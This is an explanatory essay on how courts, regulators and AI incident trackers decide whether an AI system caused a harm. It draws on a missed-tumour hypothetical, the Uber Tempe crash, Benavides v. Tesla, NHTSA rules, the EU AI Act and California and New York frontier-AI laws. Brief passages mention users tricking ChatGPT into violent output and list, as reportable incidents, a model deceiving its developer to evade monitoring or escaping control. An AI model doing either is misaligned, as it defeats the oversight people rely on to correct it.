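# When does an incident count as caused by AI?

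## Kinds of cause: but-for, contributing, proximate and primary

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help to read medical scans, drive cars and answer questions from people in distress, and some of these uses end in injury or death. Courts then have to decide whether AI caused the harm before they can award compensation, and regulators before they can say which events a company must report. Incident databases, which collect accounts of AI failures, have to decide the same thing to choose what to list. Forecasting platforms, where people put probabilities on future events, have to decide it to settle questions about AI disasters. These institutions use different tests, so an event may count as caused by AI under one but not another.

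In a hypothetical case, a hospital runs its chest scans through an AI system. One patient's scan shows an early tumour, but the system reports the scan as clear. The doctor on duty, whose job is to check the report, accepts it and sends the patient home. Eight months later, another doctor finds the tumour. By then it has spread, and a cure that was likely at the first visit is no longer possible.

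Whether the AI caused the harm depends on the kind of cause. A but-for cause is something without which the harm would probably not have happened in substantially the same way. The misreading qualifies if a correct report would have led to treatment in time. The doctor's acceptance of the report also qualifies, and the test allows both. In its 2020 ruling that federal law protects LGBT workers from job discrimination, the US Supreme Court noted that events often have "multiple but-for causes" and that such a cause need not be the primary one (Bloomberg Law, *Legal Test for Other Job Bias Claims Clarified in LGBT Decision*, 2020).

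A contributing cause is one of several factors that helped to produce a harm, whether or not it was the main one. The misreading and the doctor's trust in it were both contributing causes. A rota that gave the doctor four minutes per scan might be one too, even if nobody can show that another minute would have saved the patient.

The primary cause is the factor that someone judges to have mattered most, which is a stricter test than but-for. In the scan example, the hospital's software team would name the misreading, and a medical licensing board would probably name the doctor. The legal scholar Wex Malone argued in 1956 that people pick out "the cause" of an event according to their practical interests, a view discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Malone concluded that there was nothing more to causation than this, but one can accept his point about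 choosing a single cause without accepting that conclusion.

A proximate cause is one close enough to the harm, or that made the harm foreseeable enough, for the law to attach responsibility to it. Lawyers have no precise definition, but they say that the cause must not be remote, and that the harm must not be a coincidence or come about in a freakish way. Misreading a scan is dangerous because it can delay a cancer diagnosis, so when it does, the misreading would normally count as a proximate cause.

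The doctor's decision could still break the legal chain between the AI system's behaviour and the harm. It is an intervening act, a person's decision that comes between the two. In the Anglo-American tradition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such an act breaks the chain only if the person acts voluntarily, independently of any motive that the first party supplied, and with great culpability, which usually means intentionally, sometimes recklessly, but not merely negligently. A doctor who carelessly trusts a false report does not meet that standard, but one who sees the tumour and signs the report anyway probably does. Courts judge people and companies, not software, so the earlier conduct at issue would be the manufacturer's or the hospital's. The same argument recurs in the lawsuits over chatbot deaths.

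### Where the but-for test gives trouble

The result of the but-for test depends on what we imagine happening instead. If the AI's report had been correct, the patient would have lived. If the hospital had not used AI at all, the doctor would have read the scan alone and might have missed the tumour too. The AI's error can therefore be a but-for cause of a harm when the hospital's use of AI is not. Conversely, a system that misses fewer tumours than doctors do will still miss some that a doctor would have caught. Courts usually decline to treat an act as a cause if it lowered the probability of the harm, even where the particular harm depended on it. A hospital could make that argument about its decision to adopt the system, but it would be a poor answer to a complaint about the error itself.

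A serious mistake can also fail the but-for test if the harm would have happened anyway. In the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Doull v. Foster* (2021), a nurse practitioner had attributed a patient's breathlessness to asthma and allergies at three visits in the spring of 2011. That May, hospital doctors found blood clots in the patient's lungs. She died in 2015 of complications from a rare disease that such clots can cause. The family's expert testified that a diagnosis that spring could have prevented the disease. The defence's expert testified that the disease had already been developing for months, so the outcome would have been the same. The jury found that the missed diagnosis was negligent but had not caused the later illness or the death, and the court let the verdict stand. If the tumour in the scan example had already spread by the day of the scan, the misreading would fail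 the test for the same reason.

The but-for test sometimes excludes too much. The Massachusetts model jury instruction *Motor Vehicle Negligence* (2024) gives the example of two campers who each neglect a campfire in a dry forest. The fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone. If only one camper had been negligent, the lodge would still have burned, so neither camper's negligence is a but-for cause, and on a strict reading nobody is liable. Now suppose the hospital recalls a patient only when the AI and the doctor, reading separately, both see a tumour, and both miss it. Each miss was enough to send the patient home. The law is less settled here than with the fires, because courts mostly refuse to impose liability when each of several failures to act would have been enough to cause the harm. Liability might depend largely on whether a judge treats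 a false "clear" as an act or as a failure to warn.

The but-for test also counts too many things as causes. Oxygen in the air over England was necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada, and Henry VIII's obesity probably was too, but nobody would list either as a cause. Similarly, if a navigation app sends a driver down a street at the moment a tree falls across it, the app's choice passes the test because the driver would have been safe on any other route.

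For the merged fires, American courts long used the "substantial factor" test from the first two Restatements of Torts, which are influential summaries of US injury law. Under this test, a defendant could be liable for a large enough part in the harm even if the harm would have happened anyway, so each fire qualifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that the test gives the right answer mainly because it is too vague to give a wrong one. Courts also used it in asbestos cases, where a worker may have breathed fibres from several companies' products and cannot show which exposures were necessary. But judges began using the phrase in ordinary cases, where it blurred the factual question with the question of how far liability should reach. In *Doull*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court dropped the test as "unnecessarily confusing". Jurors there now apply the but-for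 test. In the rare case of merged fires, they are instructed that it is enough that the defendant's conduct could have done the damage without the other cause.

According to *Motor Vehicle Negligence*, the plaintiff must show that a person in the defendant's position could reasonably have foreseen the harm, though not the exact manner in which it came about. This foreseeability requirement excludes the falling tree, because a tree hitting a car is not a foreseeable result of route planning. An untreated tumour, however, is a foreseeable result of a misread scan. One exception to the rule is that a defendant who injures someone with an unusually thin skull is liable for the full injury, even if its extent was unforeseeable.

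### Who has to prove it

Even when the test is clear, there is often little evidence about what would have happened otherwise. If a crewman drowns after somebody has destroyed the tug's life preserver, it may be impossible to know whether anyone would have thrown it in time and far enough. When nobody can know, the side with the burden of proof loses. In a Massachusetts injury claim, the plaintiff must show that the defendant's negligence was more likely than not the cause. Suppose a software mistake delays treatment of a patient's tumour. The claim fails if experts agree that prompt treatment would have cured 40 per cent of such patients, but succeeds if the figure is 60 per cent, even though the software made the same mistake. Some courts soften this rule by asking whether the conduct was necessary to the chance of harm, instead of to the harm itself.

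The European Union has moved part of the burden. Its revised product liability law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once that person has put forward enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence, and Article 10 then sets out when a court must presume what the claimant cannot prove:

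- It must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.
- It must presume the causal link if the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- It must presume the defect, the link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them despite disclosure, "in particular due to technical or scientific complexity", and shows that what remains unproved is likely.

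The defendant can rebut all of these. There is also a precedent for them. In *Sanofi Pasteur*, a 2017 vaccine case, the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to infer defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence even without scientific consensus, as Mondaq's *Defective by Design* notes.

The scan patient would probably find it hardest to prove that the tool was defective. The directive's standard is the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and one wrong reading does not show that a diagnostic tool falls below it. If she proved a defect, however, a cancer found late would be damage typical of such a defect, and the manufacturer would have to prove that the tumour had already spread. If experts were as divided as they were in *Doull*, this burden of proof could reverse the result. The doctor's carelessness would not reduce the manufacturer's liability to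 the patient, because Article 13 does not allow a reduction for a third party's act or omission.

The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to write them into national law. A scan reader that went on sale in 2025 is still covered by the 1985 directive, which has no such presumptions.

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims outside product liability, which could have applied to a hospital as well as a manufacturer. It too would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality, and it would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. The Commission's 2025 work programme listed the proposal for withdrawal because there was "No foreseeable agreement".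 IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reported the withdrawal in the context of industry pressure for simpler rules. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025, and its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made it official that October. A patient who wants to sue the hospital for relying on the AI therefore depends on national law.

### The engineers' objection

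Many safety engineers think it is a mistake to start by looking for a single cause. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen in some technologies, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and are so tightly coupled that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, with accidents happening when the holes line up. Some holes are errors by people on the spot, and others are management decisions that may have lain dormant for years. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, stopped modelling accidents as chains of events. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control, and investigators ask why each level, from the software up to the regulator, failed to keep the system within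 safe limits.

A death in Tempe, Arizona, gives the objection some force. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and discarded the record of her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it never predicted her path. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard,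 in case of false alarms, and not to use emergency braking that could only make a crash less severe. They relied on the human operator to take over, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

Most of these choices had a reason. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. It had cut the crew from two people to one after making the monitoring job simpler. The operator had driven the same route 73 times without trouble, and people learn to stop watching when nothing goes wrong. Cameras pointed at her could have shown what she was doing, but Uber's staff rarely checked the footage. It is hard to single out one thing in this account as the cause of the death.

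Congress nevertheless requires the board to determine the probable cause of the accidents it investigates. The board chose the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. The table compares the board's conclusions with a rough application of the but-for test.

| Factor | Place in the NTSB's conclusions | But-for cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator distracted by her phone | Probable cause | Yes; an attentive operator would likely have avoided the crash or reduced its force |
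| Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators | Contributing factor | Plausible, but hard to prove |
| Pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs | Contributing factor | Yes, as to the crossing |
| Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing | Contributing factor | Uncertain |
| System's failure to classify the pedestrian and predict her path | In the findings, as a limitation that Uber did not manage | Very probably |
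| Volvo's emergency braking switched off | In the findings, as a lost layer of safety | Possibly; Volvo's simulations suggested that it might have prevented or softened the crash |

The board listed the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian neither as the probable cause nor, in its own right, as a contributing factor. A tracker that counted only primary causes and accepted the board's findings would classify the Tempe crash as human error, while one that used the but-for test would almost certainly count it as an AI incident. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, agreed with the conclusions but wrote separately that "automation played a significant part" and that the crash was predictable and avoidable, which differs from Perrow's view of such accidents. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, called the division between probable cause and contributing factors "highly surprising",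 given research showing that even short periods of watching an automated car reduce a person's vigilance. By law, the board does not assign fault, and a plaintiff cannot use its reports as evidence in a suit for damages.

Leveson's questions are more useful than "what was the cause?" for preventing the next crash, and the board's recommendations, which went to federal and state authorities as well as to Uber, suggest that its investigators agreed. But a judge has to rule for one side, a database editor has to include the event or leave it out, and a forecasting question has to close as yes or no. The NTSB again set out to determine a single probable cause when it opened its inquiry into a 2026 collision between a Waymo car and a student. Some legal theorists accept that causation comes in degrees and hold that the law draws a line between them, as people do between middle age and old age.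 The line is partly arbitrary, but people can apply it consistently if they say where it lies.

The engineers' objection is also stronger against some tests than others. It nearly rules out the primary-cause test, which requires the ranking that they reject. It mostly leaves the but-for test intact, because a dozen factors can pass that test at once and the AI need only be one of them.

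## How incident trackers and regulators define the link to AI

A regulator looking for defects early cannot wait for proof of what caused each accident. It can collect reports on weaker grounds and investigate later, but its data will then include events in which the AI made no error. Trackers and regulators make this trade-off differently, and US crash reporting requires the least causal proof.

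### Crash reports: was the automation on?

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires the companies it names to report certain crashes on public roads. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, covers a crash if automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The order applies to automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and to "Level 2" systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed but require the driver to keep watching the road.

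| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a person taken to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report on this ground |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
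| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less | Monthly report if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck something | No report |

The reporting rule does not require evidence that the automation contributed to the crash. A driver's attempt to switch the system on counts as engagement even if the system did not turn on. The company must also report crashes based on allegations, such as those in a lawsuit or news story, whether or not it has verified the facts. A car can be "involved" without touching anything if someone alleges that its braking contributed to a collision between other vehicles. The Tempe crash would have met this test because the driving system was on and a pedestrian died, even though the NTSB named the operator as the probable cause.

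NHTSA kept these rules after a public consultation. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (May 2026), the agency explained that the 30 seconds allow for the time it takes to pass control between car and driver, and for confusion about which of them is driving. Without this window, a crash would be missing from the data if the system handed back control just before impact. One commenter wanted the agency to stop collecting Level 2 reports, but NHTSA refused because those reports had informed numerous investigations. It plans to write the order into permanent regulations.

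The rule's weakness is that engagement is poor evidence of blame. If a drunk driver hits an automated car from behind at a red light and an air bag inflates, the company must report the crash. NHTSA designed the 2025 damage thresholds partly to filter out minor collisions in which a stopped automated car is hit, though it accepts that a stationary automated car can contribute to a crash. Because of these thresholds, the number of reported crashes could have fallen after June 2025 even if no car became safer.

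NHTSA warns on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. Some crashes appear more than once, and early reports can be incomplete. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so the reports alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate. In the May notice, NHTSA called the order an "early-warning mechanism" and said it was not currently designed for like-for-like comparisons.

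### Gross count and net effect

NHTSA expects companies to report about 9,100 crashes a year, 3,704 of them with Level 2 systems and 5,425 with automated driving systems. This is a gross count of harmful events in which AI was involved. The net effect is the change in total harm compared with a world without the AI, and it can be a reduction even when the gross count is high.

Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over a certain distance, and automated cars covering the same distance have 60. Of those 60, 45 would also have happened with a human driver, and 15 are new, such as a crash caused by a car braking suddenly for a shadow. Automation has also prevented 55 crashes that human drivers would have had. The gross count is 60, automation was a but-for cause of 15, and the net effect is 40 fewer crashes. A critic of automated cars and the cars' manufacturer could therefore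 both quote correct figures and appear to contradict each other.

The 55 prevented crashes leave no reports, so incident trackers cannot find the net effect by counting more carefully. Measuring it requires a comparison group and a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. For the scan reader, researchers would have to compare the number of tumours missed with and without the software. The number missed without it would include tumours that the software found but a tired doctor would have overlooked.

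A health regulator that copied NHTSA's order, which does not apply to hospitals, would count the missed tumour simply because the software had read the scan. It would also count a case in which the software found the tumour and the doctor overruled it.

### Dividing the blame: *Benavides v. Tesla*

Courts require much more than evidence that an automated system was engaged, and a jury can divide responsibility by percentage. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while reaching for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who had been standing beside it. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the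 collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to the driver, McGee, and 33 per cent to Tesla. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, it found that a defect in Autopilot and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) described McGee's distraction as a but-for cause and reported that Tesla owed more than $42 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages.

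These percentages measure responsibility rather than causation. If the crash would not have happened without both an inattentive driver and a defective system, each was fully a but-for cause. As with the Tempe crash, a tracker of primary causes would probably leave this death out, while one that used the but-for test would count it. Weighting deaths by fault would attribute a third of a death to Autopilot, which might suit an insurer but would fit poorly in a list of events.

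Tesla's supporters dispute the verdict by comparing the car with others of its time. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), four business groups argue that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash, because McGee was pressing the accelerator and overriding the safety features. The plaintiffs compared the car with a hypothetical Tesla that kept Autopilot off on unsuitable roads, monitored the driver with a camera, or braked for hazards outside its lane. The business groups reply that such braking would also have caused false alarms, and perhaps rear-end collisions. Both sides' comparisons could be right, because removing Autopilot is a different change from improving it. McGee's testimony matters to the comparison without Autopilot, since a driver who expects the car to stop may take his eyes off the road for longer than he would in an ordinary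 car.

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, holding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. On 9 July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) page lists the appeal as pending.

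### "Implicated" in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public archive that volunteers and researchers have built from news stories, court filings and similar documents. It requires a causal link to AI but accepts an allegation of one. Its current rules, in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 1 October 2026), define an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". A system is implicated if it played an important role in the chain of events, even if it was not the only or main cause.

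Before creating an entry, an editor works through five questions:

1. Is there a specific event, as opposed to a trend or a general risk?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the AI help to produce the harmful event?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essentials?

For the third question, the guide recommends the but-for test. A court filing that contains citations made up by an AI tool passes this test. The guide's model entry concerns an emergency bankruptcy motion from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated errors. Lawyers are supposed to check what they file, but the AI is still part of the causal chain when they fail to do so. If a company's AI programme exposes employees' data because of ordinary faults in access control, the event is outside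 the database's scope. The company collected the data for AI, but no AI component caused the leak.

The guide phrases the but-for question in more than one way. In one place editors must imagine events without the AI system, and in another without its "action, output, omission, or delegated authority". If the doctor in the scan example would have missed the tumour too, the case counts only under the second wording. In practice, a credible report that the false "clear" delayed treatment would probably be enough to include the case, because the database's editors do not try to settle every disputed fact.

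The database also counts some near misses as incidents. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power in time, the event counts. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, the event usually does not count, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

### What the editors learned from 750 incidents

Even with a definition, editors must decide where one incident ends and the next begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and identifies several recurring difficulties.

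The timing of an incident can be hard to establish. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and hard to say when the harm ended, since some children went into foster care. Editors of an incident tracker could record one scandal or a separate incident for each family, which would greatly change the number of incidents but not the AI's causal role.

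Repeated events raise a similar problem. A translation tool can make the same offensive error for many users, and a chatbot with millions of users can harm thousands even if it rarely makes things up. The database has a "variant" category for separate events that involve the same system, similar causes and similar harm. A single entry may therefore stand for one injury or a pattern of them, and the number of entries per year depends partly on how editors grouped events.

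Some harms are visible only across a population. YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more election fraud content to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed, but Paeth and colleagues see a danger to society if polarisation is itself a harm. The database includes such cases, though its editors find them the hardest to analyse and compare. A but-for test is difficult to use here because there is no single injury to apply it to.

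The most serious problem is that the causal facts may be unattainable. Companies often hold technical details that outsiders cannot see, but even they may have kept poor logs or lost them. Mandatory reporting would not fully solve this. No one can observe what would have happened without the AI, so better records can make a conclusion about it more probable but not certain. The editors deal with this by recording the uncertainty. In one classification scheme on the platform, annotators mark each suspected technical cause as known or only potential, and later reviewers can change the label. This seems better than leaving out every uncertain case, as long as people who use the totals keep the labels.

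### "Directly or indirectly": the OECD and CSET

In *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A serious incident involves a more severe form of such harm, including death. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

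An incident becomes a serious incident when the harm is severe enough, and no stronger proof of causation is required. A hazard becomes an incident when harm happens. The AI Incident Database counts the robot that a worker stopped in time as an incident, but under the OECD's wording it is a hazard because nobody was hurt. Paeth and colleagues planned to align the database's "issues", its term for potential harms, with the OECD's hazards, but the 2026 guide still uses "issue" and still counts near harm as an incident.

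"Indirectly" clearly covers the scan patient, whose harm came through the doctor's decision. Read literally, it might also cover the navigation app and the falling tree, since the definition does not expressly require the harm to be foreseeable. Whoever applies the definition has to decide how far "indirectly" extends, and two countries could decide differently.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) chose a narrower phrase. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase required that a harm can be "directly linked" to an AI system's behaviour. They separated tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as discrimination. The missed tumour would count as tangible harm if annotators accept a false report that a doctor relied on as a direct link. But they could easily read "directly" as excluding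 this case, and the database's broader term "implicated" avoids that dispute.

CSET's annotators still disagreed, though less often, after the centre revised its definitions, examples and instructions over several rounds. Paeth and colleagues attribute this partly to annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. Intangible harm was particularly difficult to annotate because it is often impossible to tell whether it happened or only could have happened. Two trackers could therefore use the same definitions and still report different numbers of incidents.

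CSET researchers Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Frase have also proposed ways to get better evidence. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) recommended combining mandatory reports from organisations with voluntary reports and reports from the public. Their follow-up, *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime* (2025), set out what a mandatory report should contain, including the type of event, the severity of the harm, technical data, the people affected and the circumstances. Investigators could use a standard form like this to re-examine later whether AI caused the incident, even if the company that filed the report had got it wrong.

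### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires more proof of causation than the other reporting rules here, though less than a court would. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report once it has established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases. A European provider may therefore first consider whether its system probably caused the incident, whereas an American car manufacturer must report even an unproven allegation within five days.

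The European Commission published draft guidance on these duties in September 2025. The draft explains the causal link with a but-for test. It counts indirect harm, such as harm to a patient whose doctor relied on an AI system's wrong analysis, but excludes unexpected user errors. A but-for test alone cannot justify that exclusion, because even when a user makes an unexpected error, the harm might not have happened without the AI's output.

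The two rules are consistent if "unexpected" means unforeseeable. The exclusion would then work like the law's limit on proximate cause and would not cover a doctor's misplaced trust. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. A provider can hardly call overreliance unexpected when the law requires it to plan for it. If the exclusion instead covered any case in which the user ignored the instructions, a provider could write "the doctor must check every scan" in the manual and report almost nothing. The guidance would be clearer if it explicitly tied the exclusion to foreseeability.

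The EU has postponed the high-risk rules that these reports depend on. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Medical devices are in the second group, and Article 73 of the AI Act limits reports about them to breaches of fundamental rights. The manufacturer of the scan reader would instead normally report the missed tumour under the EU's 2017 medical device regulation, which also covers serious harm that a device indirectly led to.

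## When a person acts between the AI and the harm

When a fraudster has a chatbot write letters to pensioners, a human decision comes between the AI's output and the victim, as it did in the scan example. The fraud is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause or assist harm. The chatbot itself may be working as its makers designed it. The missed tumour began with a malfunction, in which an AI system does something harmful that its makers or operators did not intend. The error then reached the patient through failed human oversight, because the doctor responsible for checking the output let it through, though without meaning any harm.

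### Two ways to sort the causes

The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies each AI risk in its database by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether it was intentional (an expected result of pursuing some goal), and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each classification also allows the answer "other", which for the cause includes risks that come from people and AI interacting.

In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) applied these questions to 1,480 risks from published frameworks. They attributed 42 per cent to AI systems, 38 per cent to humans and 21 per cent to "other". Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35 per cent. Most (62 per cent) arose after deployment, and 13 per cent arose before it.

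Those figures show what authors write about. For actual events, the MIT AI Risk Repository has a tracker that classifies reports in the AI Incident Database using the same questions. About half of those incidents were intentional, and only 2 per cent arose before deployment. According to the repository's timeline, the intentional share and the share attributed to humans both rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Much of the growth comes from fakes and fraud. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, and TIME found that reports of malicious actors using AI had risen eightfold since 2022. A tracker that excluded deliberate harm would therefore lose about half its entries and most of this trend.

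The tracker uses a language model to classify incidents. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers classified ten incidents separately and then agreed on a final answer. On the causal questions, all eight models tested matched that final answer more often than the two experts had matched each other. The sample is small, but it suggests that experts reading the same reports can disagree about what caused an incident.

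*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from Georgetown's CSET, sorts incidents by how the harm came about. It describes six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional.

| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer built the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | A user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions | Forum users cloned celebrities' voices to produce hateful recordings |
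| Attack on an AI system | An attacker interferes with the system or gets round its safeguards | Users tricked ChatGPT into producing violent content |
| AI failure | The system makes an error, breaks down or gives biased output | An Arkansas program miscalculated home-care hours for over 19 per cent of recipients |
| Failed human oversight | The person supervising the system does not correct it | Doctors followed an opioid risk score because they feared losing their licences |
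| Integration harm | A working system does damage in the setting where someone deploys it | Starbucks's scheduling software gave staff unpredictable hours |

Hoffmann tested the scheme on 200 random incidents from the AI Incident Database. AI failure played a part in 89. In another 48, she could not tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary model or built a harmful one, because outsiders rarely know which model was involved. She concluded that most incidents were unintentional, whereas MIT's tracker, which uses the same database, classifies about half as intentional. The samples differ in date, and the classification rules also differ. Hoffmann treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise, and she can assign several mechanisms to one incident, while MIT's scheme allows only one answer to each question.

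That difference matters in the case of an English test that immigrants to the United Kingdom took. The testing company, ETS, used voice recognition software to catch people who sat the test for others. Over three years, the software flagged 97 per cent of recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, and they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The government cancelled visas and began deportations. Hoffmann uses the case to illustrate failed oversight, but the flawed software also makes it an AI failure. Under MIT's scheme, an editor would have to choose between the software, the staff and "other".

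The missed tumour fits the same two CSET mechanisms. In MIT's scheme it is unintentional and happened after deployment, but the choice between "human" and "AI" depends on whether the editor looks at the false report or the doctor's decision to trust it. "Other" seems the best answer, though it doesn't show that both the AI and the doctor erred.

### What California and New York require companies to report

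California and New York have passed laws that draw their own distinction between human and machine causes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

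SB 53 as enacted and the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) list the same four kinds of "critical safety incident". Both laws apply to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train.

| Reportable incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
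| A "catastrophic risk" comes about | Yes, but very large property damage is enough |
| The developer or user loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | None |

The last category does not cover deception during a test designed to provoke it. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has happened. Under both laws, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

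The causal test is in the definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model, or use of it, will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
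- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Neither law defines "materially contribute". The phrase is closest to a contributing cause that meets some minimum size. Both laws also exclude risks from information that a person could find in much the same form elsewhere. This brings back part of the but-for test, because the model's help does not count if the person could have managed without it. But the other source cannot be another foundation model, the kind of general-purpose system that underlies chatbots. This exception avoids the problem of the merged campfires, since two companies whose models give the same dangerous answer cannot each use the other's model as an excuse.

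The definition treats a human who acts between the model and the harm differently in each branch. The weapons branch assumes that such a person exists, because the model only helps. The cyberattack branch excludes events with meaningful human supervision. A terrorist's misuse of a model to make a weapon can therefore count, but a hack in which a criminal closely supervises the same model does not, however much damage it causes.

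New York's original bill covered harm "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's model, in the wording on the New York State Senate's page for the bill. Under the bill's text, the New York State Legislature's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, harm by an "intervening human actor" counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The amended act drops this rule, and SB 53's definitions contain nothing like it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the standard both laws now share as broad.

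New York kept a small part of the old rule by letting a large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. This seems sensible for a reporting law, because the state learns of the incident first and the company can dispute the blame later.

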